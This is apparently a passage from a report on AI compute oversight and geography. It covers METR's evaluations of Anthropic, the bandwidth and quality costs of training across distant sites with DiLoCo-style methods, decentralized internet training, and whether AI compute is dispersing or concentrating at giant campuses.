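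METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

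This kind of access depends on the company's consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where it had relied on redacted material. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

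Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems in October, about three weeks before METR published that assessment (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat also matter.

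Overseeing five companies would cover the frontier developers, who used about 38 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, while inspecting the five largest campuses would cover about 13 percent. Company oversight would also still work if a developer moved to other sites or trained with less compute. METR has piloted risk assessments with all five companies except SpaceXAI, and with Amazon. SpaceX has signed the voluntary White House Accord, which includes independent audits according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

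Evaluators inside a company can miss what it hides from them, and they have no access to a secret project run by a state or an unknown developer. Site inspections could help with the first problem by providing evidence that doesn't come from the developer. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute, but Anthropic rents its chips from Amazon, Google and others, which have their own records of what they supplied. An auditor who compared the developer's figures with those records, and then counted some racks at random, could find a large discrepancy without seeing the code or data on the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls audits of this kind "novel" and relatively invasive.

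## Can one model be trained across many distant sites?

A company can train one model across several of its own sites if fast fiber connects them. Google trained leading Gemini models across multiple data centers in 2023 and 2025, though it hasn't disclosed how far apart they were. Training methods that exchange data less often can work over much slower links, and in 2026 Google reported using such a method to train a small model across four US regions. Independent contributors have also trained models over the ordinary internet, but a record-setting 2026 run of this kind used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

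### How much data the sites exchange

In standard training, sites that share a run have to average their corrections at every step, which for a model of a trillion numbers means exchanging two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If a step takes ten seconds, two sites need a link of:

16 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) in each direction

This assumes that the sites can send corrections continuously while their chips keep calculating. If the chips had to stop and wait, and the company accepted a 5 percent slowdown, each exchange could last only half a second and the link would have to carry 32 Tbit/s.

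A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) would take 27 minutes for each exchange. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, one pair of dedicated fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, or 51 Tbit/s in total. A company with its own cable between two cities could therefore fit even the 32 Tbit/s exchange on a single pair.

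Distance adds little delay, as long as each copy of the model stays within one site. Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. A signal takes at least 11 milliseconds to make the round trip, which is about 0.1 percent of a ten-second training step.

### Google's and Microsoft's networks

Google was early to train a leading model across multiple sites. *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the first Gemini models, says that the largest, Gemini Ultra, used groups of TPUs in multiple data centers, and that Google's network was fast enough for the standard training method. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that training involved multiple sites with several clusters at each, but wouldn't say how many sites. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, again in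 multiple data centers. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, and Google attributed the rest to hardware failures and recovery from them.

These runs show that Google can train a frontier model across multiple buildings without losing much time. They don't show that it can do so across half a continent, because Google gives no distances and Epoch AI describes the Gemini 2.5 buildings as close together. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) confirms the use of multiple data centers but doesn't settle how far apart they were. In 2026, Google Cloud said it could connect 134,000 of its newest TPUs in one data center and combine more than a million across several sites into one training cluster. At 134,000 per data center, a million TPUs would fill at least eight data centers. Google was describing what the network can do and has not tied the claim to a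 particular training run.

Microsoft has disclosed more about distance but less about results. In November 2025 it announced that a dedicated network would join its Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses, and later others, into what it calls an AI superfactory. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* puts the network at 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier for other uses. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, said that developers now needed to train across regions, a problem nobody had faced before because nobody had reached the necessary scale. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a more flexible use, in which the company assigns pre-training, reinforcement learning and data generation to whichever sites suit them.

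Neither announcement gives the speed of the link between the two campuses or names a model that trained on both. The Wisconsin campus was also unfinished at the time. Microsoft completed its first data center there in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). SemiAnalysis reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also carrying out plans to spread large training runs over several campuses.

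The clearest public long-distance test came from Nvidia. In May 2025, according to Epoch AI, it used a similar approach to train a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

### A ten-gigawatt run on paper

Epoch AI worked out whether the standard method could support a run eight times the size of Colossus 2. Its imaginary network has data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber to connect them. Each site exchanges data only with its neighbors in a ring, so adding sites doesn't increase the load on each link. The calculation goes like this:

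1. The model has 72 trillion numbers and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. That takes about 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4.
2. Each step processes 1.1 billion tokens. Beyond that size, Epoch AI expects extra data in a step to improve the model little. The run therefore needs about 1.8 million steps.
3. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete a step every 4.8 seconds. A 5 percent slowdown leaves about 250 milliseconds for each exchange.
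4. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. At 6,000 Tbit/s, sending the corrections takes another 190 milliseconds or so, which just fits.

A link of 6,000 Tbit/s has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and the rest for switches. Ten gigawatts of data centers would cost $380 billion at Epoch AI's usual rate, so the network would add about 0.1 percent to the cost.

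The least certain number is the amount of data per step, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller models. If the useful maximum were half as large, steps would take half as long and the links would need roughly twice the capacity, but the network would still be a tiny part of the budget. The practical difficulties are harder to quantify. A company would need permits for cables through many states, and each link adds a possible point of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get the power, and to use networks of sites mainly for clusters above 10 GW.

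### Exchanging less often

Companies without such links can exchange corrections less often. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known way of doing this in 2023 and called it DiLoCo, for Distributed Low-Communication. One round has six steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own part of the data for many steps, say 100, without contacting the others.
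3. Each site compares its new copy with the starting copy to see how far every number has moved.
4. The sites send each other these changes and average them.
5. An "outer optimizer" uses the average to update the starting copy. It also has momentum, meaning that it carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.
6. Every site loads the updated copy and begins the next round.

For M sites, the update is:

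Average change = sum of (starting copy − site's new copy) ÷ M

Next shared copy = outer optimizer (starting copy, average change)

Without the momentum in the fifth step, the method would amount to averaging the sites' models, which the researchers found gave much worse results.

With an exchange every 100 steps, the two sites in the earlier example have 1,000 seconds to send 16 trillion bits, so they need only 16 Gbit/s. They can reduce this further by rounding each change to four bits instead of 16:

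| Steps between exchanges | Link needed at 16 bits | Link needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s |
| 100 | 16 Gbit/s | 4 Gbit/s |
| 500 | 3.2 Gbit/s | 0.8 Gbit/s |

The table gives averages. If both sites trained for 1,000 seconds and then stopped to send everything over a 16 Gbit/s line, the transfer would take another 1,000 seconds, doubling the length of the run. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments to address this. The sites send different fragments at different times and keep training while the data travels, so the link is always in use and the chips rarely wait.

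### What it costs in quality

The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so DiLoCo can produce a worse model than standard training. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested the method with eight groups of chips on a standard collection of web text. The resulting model was as good as one from standard training, and the groups communicated 500 times less.

Later work found a cost. From the results of *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a Google study of how DiLoCo performs at different sizes, Epoch AI calculated that going from one group to eight was like losing a third of the training compute. Put the other way, eight groups need 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the extra compute for n sites is:

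Compute multiplier = 1.5^(log n ÷ log 8)

That gives 1.14 for two sites, 1.8 for 23 and about 6 for 10,000. A 100-day run over 23 sites would take more than 80 extra days, compared with at most five in Epoch AI's design with fast links. The fiber is well worth buying for a company that can afford the few hundred million dollars. But the formula is a crude extrapolation, and it ignores evidence that the efficiency loss shrinks as models grow.

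*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's newest version of DiLoCo. Earlier versions made every site wait for the slowest one. In this version, each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its model to a central program. The program waits briefly for slower learners, then combines the fragments it has received, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner fails, the others keep training, and it catches up when it returns.

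The researchers trained a model of five billion numbers on a trillion tokens, with eight learners, and simulated the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips. They compared it with standard training that can drop a failed group of chips and continue:

| Measure | Standard training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Useful working time, with failures | 58% | 88% |
| Average text score, no failures | 70.1 | 69.8 |
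| Average text score, with failures | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Average vision score, no failures | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average vision score, with failures | 59.4 | 58.6 |

The differences in quality are too small to mean much. The difference in working time is large partly because the researchers assumed that each chip fails once a year. In Meta's Llama 3 run, interruptions occurred at a rate of about one per chip every six years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 did in the simulation, where Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage was 10 to 16 percentage points. An advantage of that size would still be valuable in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

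The model's performance depended heavily on how long the central program waited for updates. In a test that mixed two generations of TPUs, the slowest learners ran 18 percent behind the fastest. When the program combined updates as soon as one learner reported, the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for the others brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

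*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Standard training is slow over such links because each step produces 192 gigabits of corrections, at 16 bits per parameter, which take 38 to 96 seconds to send.

This is good evidence that distant sites can share a training run over modest links, but only for small models. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. By that measure, the five-billion-parameter model took 3 × 10^22 operations, about 1/3,000 of a 10^26-operation run. The largest model in the paper's quality comparisons had nine billion parameters. Google may have run much larger tests privately.

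Other researchers are trying to fix the same weakness without using a central program. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, replaces the exact average with approximate mixing between sites, so that a delay or a lost connection does less damage. The paper tests this method on models of up to about a billion parameters.

### Training over the internet

DiLoCo also made it possible for strangers to pool their chips. *Agora* (2026) points out that ordinary large-scale training relies on fast links, identical chips and a stable set of machines under one operator, and a project run over the internet may have none of these. Home connections typically upload at around 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at this speed, the standard method would take 5,000 years to train a model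 like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, by having contributors exchange 8-bit updates every 100 steps. They trained for about 38 minutes, then synchronized for seven, so their chips were waiting 16 percent of the time. Covenant-72B, completed by March 2026, was about seven times as large. Its contributors used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo in which each contributor sends only part of its update, heavily compressed, and keeps track of what it left out to send later. Anyone could join, and 0G, a company that promotes decentralized AI, counts more than 70 contributors. The network rewarded them based on an automatic analysis of their updates.

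*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that its model is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. An earlier comparison, in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), included Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, so "competitive" doesn't mean close to the frontier. Training the model's 72 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens took roughly 4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/200 of a run of 10^26 operations.

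A high count of parameters, the numbers that make up a model, can make a project sound bigger than it was. Another method, DiLoCoX, is known for handling a 107-billion-parameter model, but 0G notes that this was a 4,000-step test on a small text dataset, with a simulated 1 Gbit/s connection.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest internet-based training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B did little to narrow the gap, because its compute was within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest internet-based runs.

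Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is a smaller obstacle to training over the internet than finding enough chips. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A network like that could complete about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Both comparisons are generous, because people gave Folding@home their spare computing time during a pandemic and Bitcoin pays its miners, while an AI network has to compete for chips with companies that will pay full price. Epoch AI concluded that internet-based training runs were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

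They could reach a more modest goal, a training run of 10^26 operations, much sooner. The network that trained Covenant-72B was performing about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second in December 2025. A network 14 times as fast could complete the run in 90 days. If the loss of quality grows with the number of participants as the formula above suggests, the network would have to be more than 30 times as fast to match a central run of that size. That increase is still within the 30- to 3,000-fold growth that Epoch AI considers possible.

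Data transfer fees can also be an obstacle for people who rent their machines. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), which describes a system for training across separate supercomputing centers, cites measurements on rented machines on several continents showing that these fees could exceed the cost of renting the machines.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to split

In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, and the machines that do this hardly need to communicate. They can use a slightly old copy of the model, often two to five versions behind, so they don't have to stop each time a central group of chips updates it.

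Each generating site also receives far more data than it sends. Suppose the central group finishes a new version of a trillion-parameter model every ten minutes, and the generating sites download every fifth version. Each site then has 50 minutes to receive two terabytes, which requires a 5.3 Gbit/s connection. It sends back mostly text. Ten thousand attempts of 20,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, come to less than a gigabyte.

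Prime Intellect tested training across distant sites with INTELLECT-2, an improved version of an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines generated attempts at tasks, and together they used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. About 80 percent of the compute could therefore be located almost anywhere. Although Prime Intellect specializes in distributed training, it used a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, the model's larger successor.

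Frontier developers could use the same division of labor between their own campuses with little new research. As reinforcement learning takes up more of their compute, a smaller share of it has to be in one place. But each generating site needs a complete copy of the model, and a company that wants to keep its model secret can't send it to hundreds of strangers.

### One owner or many

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) proposes the term "distributed training" for one organization using several sites and "decentralized training" for many independent parties contributing hardware. The evidence is much stronger for distributed training. Google has used multiple data centers for frontier models, Nvidia has tested a 1,000-kilometer link, and the necessary fiber is cheap compared with the chips. Nobody has publicly documented a frontier run between campuses hundreds of miles apart,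 but the obstacles look like ordinary engineering problems. Decentralized training also works, but at a scale hundreds of times smaller, and frontier companies have little reason to adopt it because they can afford more efficient data centers.

The case that would worry an inspector most, a single owner with many small sites, is harder to judge. In Parshall's example, an operator hides a run of 10^26 operations among 131 sites with 16 H100s each. DiLoCo would make the slow links between them tolerable, but each site would have to hold a whole copy of the model. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and training takes about 14 bytes per parameter, so the model could have at most about 90 billion parameters. By the formula above, splitting the work 131 ways would also take about 2.6 times as much compute. The operator could get around the memory limit by dividing the model between sites.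 The company Pluralis has done this over the internet by compressing the intermediate results up to a hundredfold, but so far only with models of about eight billion parameters.

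## What pushes AI companies to spread their compute, and what holds it together?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) may break up one of the largest AI campuses planned outside the United States. Six people told Reuters in September 2026 that officials were revising the 5-gigawatt project because of Iran's attacks on the Gulf, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Companies elsewhere have other reasons to spread out their compute, while large power deals and simpler construction favor giant campuses. These pressures have roughly balanced so far, with the world's largest site holding about 3 percent of all AI compute in September 2024 and about 4 percent in November 2026.

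### The UAE's revised plan

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented the project as a single 5 GW campus covering ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. Four of Reuters' sources said it would now "likely" become a network of data centers across the country. Two people said the first phase, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, should go ahead at the original site with added protection from air attack. If the sources are right, a fifth of the planned capacity will stay there and the other 4 GW will be spread out.

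Officials are also considering underground buildings, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, which the country has only in parts of its north and northeast. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that parts of Dubai's new airport may go underground too.

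G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project was under continuous review for security and resilience. This statement neither confirms nor denies the new layout, and it is consistent with the sources' account, since they expected the first phase to continue. The headline of Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, is more definite than the evidence supports. Reuters could not establish whether officials had settled on a new plan, or how it would affect costs and timing.

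Construction of the first phase has continued. In December, G42's data-center company, Khazna, said it had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW and was preparing the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman, another emirate. That site was already under construction in 2025, so it isn't evidence of a response to the attacks.

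Splitting the project might protect it less than moving it, because the original site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has been targeted by Iran. Ten 400 MW sites would also still be easy to find, as each would be more than three times the average size of the sites Epoch AI tracks outside the top five. But splitting the project would help even in peacetime, because a fault at one site would disrupt the power grid less. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full project could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand.

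### Other reasons to spread out

Power shortages and local opposition can both push a developer toward several medium-sized sites. Meta is building some of the largest campuses in the world, but Epoch AI projected in June that Meta would also have 170,000 to 210,000 H100e at each of four other sites, in Indiana, Idaho, Minnesota and Texas, by the end of September 2026. Together, the four would have about 780,000 H100e, as much as Meta's Prometheus campus had in late November.

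Google has spread its compute further. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Those chips together equal 2 million H100e, a third more than Colossus 2, yet Google has no campus among the five largest. Some of the chips may be for Anthropic, and some were probably not yet installed.

Developers also spread their work by renting from several cloud companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it signed deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025, then added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Epoch AI notes that even Meta, which owns most of its AI chips, agreed in 2025 to rent from CoreWeave for $14.2 billion through 2031 and from Google for $10 billion over six years.

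These deals keep a developer from depending on one supplier, but they don't necessarily create more sites. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice its cloud bill for 2025. The deal spread Anthropic's compute over more places without moving any chips, and it gave SpaceXAI a paying customer for two very large campuses. Amazon is adding sites for Anthropic. In June, Epoch AI projected that one Mississippi campus would grow from 210,000 to 510,000 H100e by September 2026, and that another would reach 630,000 a year later.

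Serving users from nearby is a fairly weak reason to spread compute. A signal takes about 130 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Abu Dhabi and back through optical fiber, while a chatbot often needs several seconds to write an answer. Distance matters more for live voice conversations. Laws that require companies to keep data inside a country could have a larger effect, because they apply however fast the connection is.

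Some governments want AI compute on their own territory even if renting it abroad would be cheaper. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished Stargate UAE cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. But the UAE's deal for American chips also supports construction in the United States, because the country agreed to invest in Stargate's US data centers as well as cut its AI ties with China. Epoch AI also lists the Emirati company G42 as a user of Lake Mariner, a site in New York State.

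Other countries are starting with little AI compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. In late November 2026, DayOne's 473 MW campus at Nusajaya, Malaysia, was the largest non-US site in Epoch AI's top five by power. It dropped out a few days later, when Epoch AI raised its estimate for Prometheus.

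The most ambitious proposals would put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and local governments can't block construction. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100. That same month, Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

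Matching Colossus 2 would take nearly 1.5 million satellites like Starcloud's, with one H100 each. Larger satellites would reduce that number, but the chips would still need as much power. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter, so panels that convert a quarter of it to electricity would have to cover 3.7 square kilometers to produce Colossus 2's 1,246 MW. The satellites would also need large radiators, because there is no air or water to carry away the heat.

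### What favors giant campuses

Building at one site saves money, but probably only a small share of the total cost. A campus can share substations, roads, fiber connections and security, and its owner negotiates with one utility and one local government. But by Epoch AI's estimate, about two-thirds of the total goes to servers and networks, which cost about the same wherever a company puts them. If a large site made everything else 10 percent cheaper, the saving would be $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or about 3 percent of the total.

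A company waiting for power could lose that much in under three months as its idle servers lost value. A developer that could get power for ten small sites three months sooner than for one large site would therefore be better off building the small ones. The large site would be better if the small ones took longer, which could happen because each needs its own permits and grid study.

The need for skilled labor is another reason to keep building in one place. Meta expected Hyperion to need about 5,000 workers at the peak of construction. Electricians and supervisors who finish one building can start on the next, which is easier if the buildings are nearly identical, as at Abilene. Ten separate sites would each need experienced people, though a single giant campus can also use up the local supply of electricians.

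Power contracts may be the strongest reason for companies to keep compute at one campus, because a company can send a new order of chips to another state much more easily than it can move a power plant. Meta's 15-year commitment to pay for gas plants at Hyperion, for example, gives it good reason to fill that site with chips.

The largest planned campuses would have much more compute than any campus has today. Sites of 2 million H100e or more are planned for Goodnight, Cedar Rapids and the UAE, and Epoch AI projected in June that Hyperion would reach 3.7 million by the start of 2028.

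Hyperion's date looks optimistic. In the same projection, the campus had no AI chips running on December 1, 2026, so Meta would have to install all 3.7 million H100e in 13 months. That is about 285,000 a month, or 2.6 times as fast as Colossus 2 grew in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that Hyperion would have 1,632 MW of power in 2028, so the campus would also need chips with almost twice the computing capacity per megawatt of those at Colossus 2.

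### Is the largest site's share growing?

If concentration were winning, the largest site's share of the world's AI compute should rise over time:

Largest site's share = its H100e ÷ H100e running worldwide

The table's totals are based on Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly chip sales since 2022 and the assumption that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. For example, the estimate for the end of September 2024 is 3.6 million H100e, the sum of sales through June. The November 2026 total is projected from 16 million at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year.

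| End of | Largest site | Its capacity (H100e) | Running worldwide (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 3.6 million | 2.8% |
| December 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 5.0 million | 2.0% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 16 million | 2.9% |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 20 million | 3.4% |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 38 million | 3.8% |

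The share rises when a record-setting site opens new buildings and falls as others catch up, so the trend depends heavily on the starting date. The share has nearly doubled since December 2024 but risen by only about a third since September 2024.

The errors are large enough to hide a change of that size. If the world's stock grew two- to threefold in 2026 instead of exactly 2.6-fold, Colossus 2's share would be between 3.4 and 4.9 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives intervals that mostly span a factor of about two. It also has no data on Google's chips from before late 2022 or on several other makers' chips from before 2024, so the earliest shares in the table are probably a little too high.

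Growth rates give a similar picture. Epoch AI's January 2026 edition of its sales data put the growth of the world's compute since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. The record for a single site, which doubles every seven months, has grown at the same rate, which would leave the share unchanged. With the more recent rate of 2.6, the share would grow by about a quarter each year:

3.3 ÷ 2.6 = 1.27

But Epoch AI's range for the record's growth is 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The share could be shrinking by 12 percent a year at the low end of that range, or doubling every year at the high end.

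The growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity could also change. Epoch AI found that the capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The largest site's share will probably fall in 2027, since Epoch AI expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of that year. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year and Colossus 2 stays at its current size, its share will drop to 1.8 percent by October 2027. If the campus expands to its planned 1,531 MW with similar chips, its share will be 2.2 percent instead.

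If Hyperion then opened on time with 3.7 million H100e, it would have 3.6 percent of the world's compute, close to Colossus 2's share today. If it reached that size six months late, it would have 2.3 percent. So a campus two and a half times as large as today's largest might only match the share that Colossus 2 has now.

### More sites do not mean more owners

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and late 2025. The largest site's share, however, was nearly the same in September 2024 and December 2025. Large companies have bought a growing share of the world's chips and spread them over many campuses.

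Most of the pressures to disperse compute would add sites without adding owners. G42 would still lead the UAE project if officials spread it across the country, and SpaceX would own every satellite in its proposed network. A developer that rents from several clouds has more suppliers, but most of them already own large amounts of compute. Governments that want compute at home are more likely to bring in new owners, as the UAE has with G42, though they can also rely on existing ones, as Indonesia does by hosting an Oracle site on the island of Batam.
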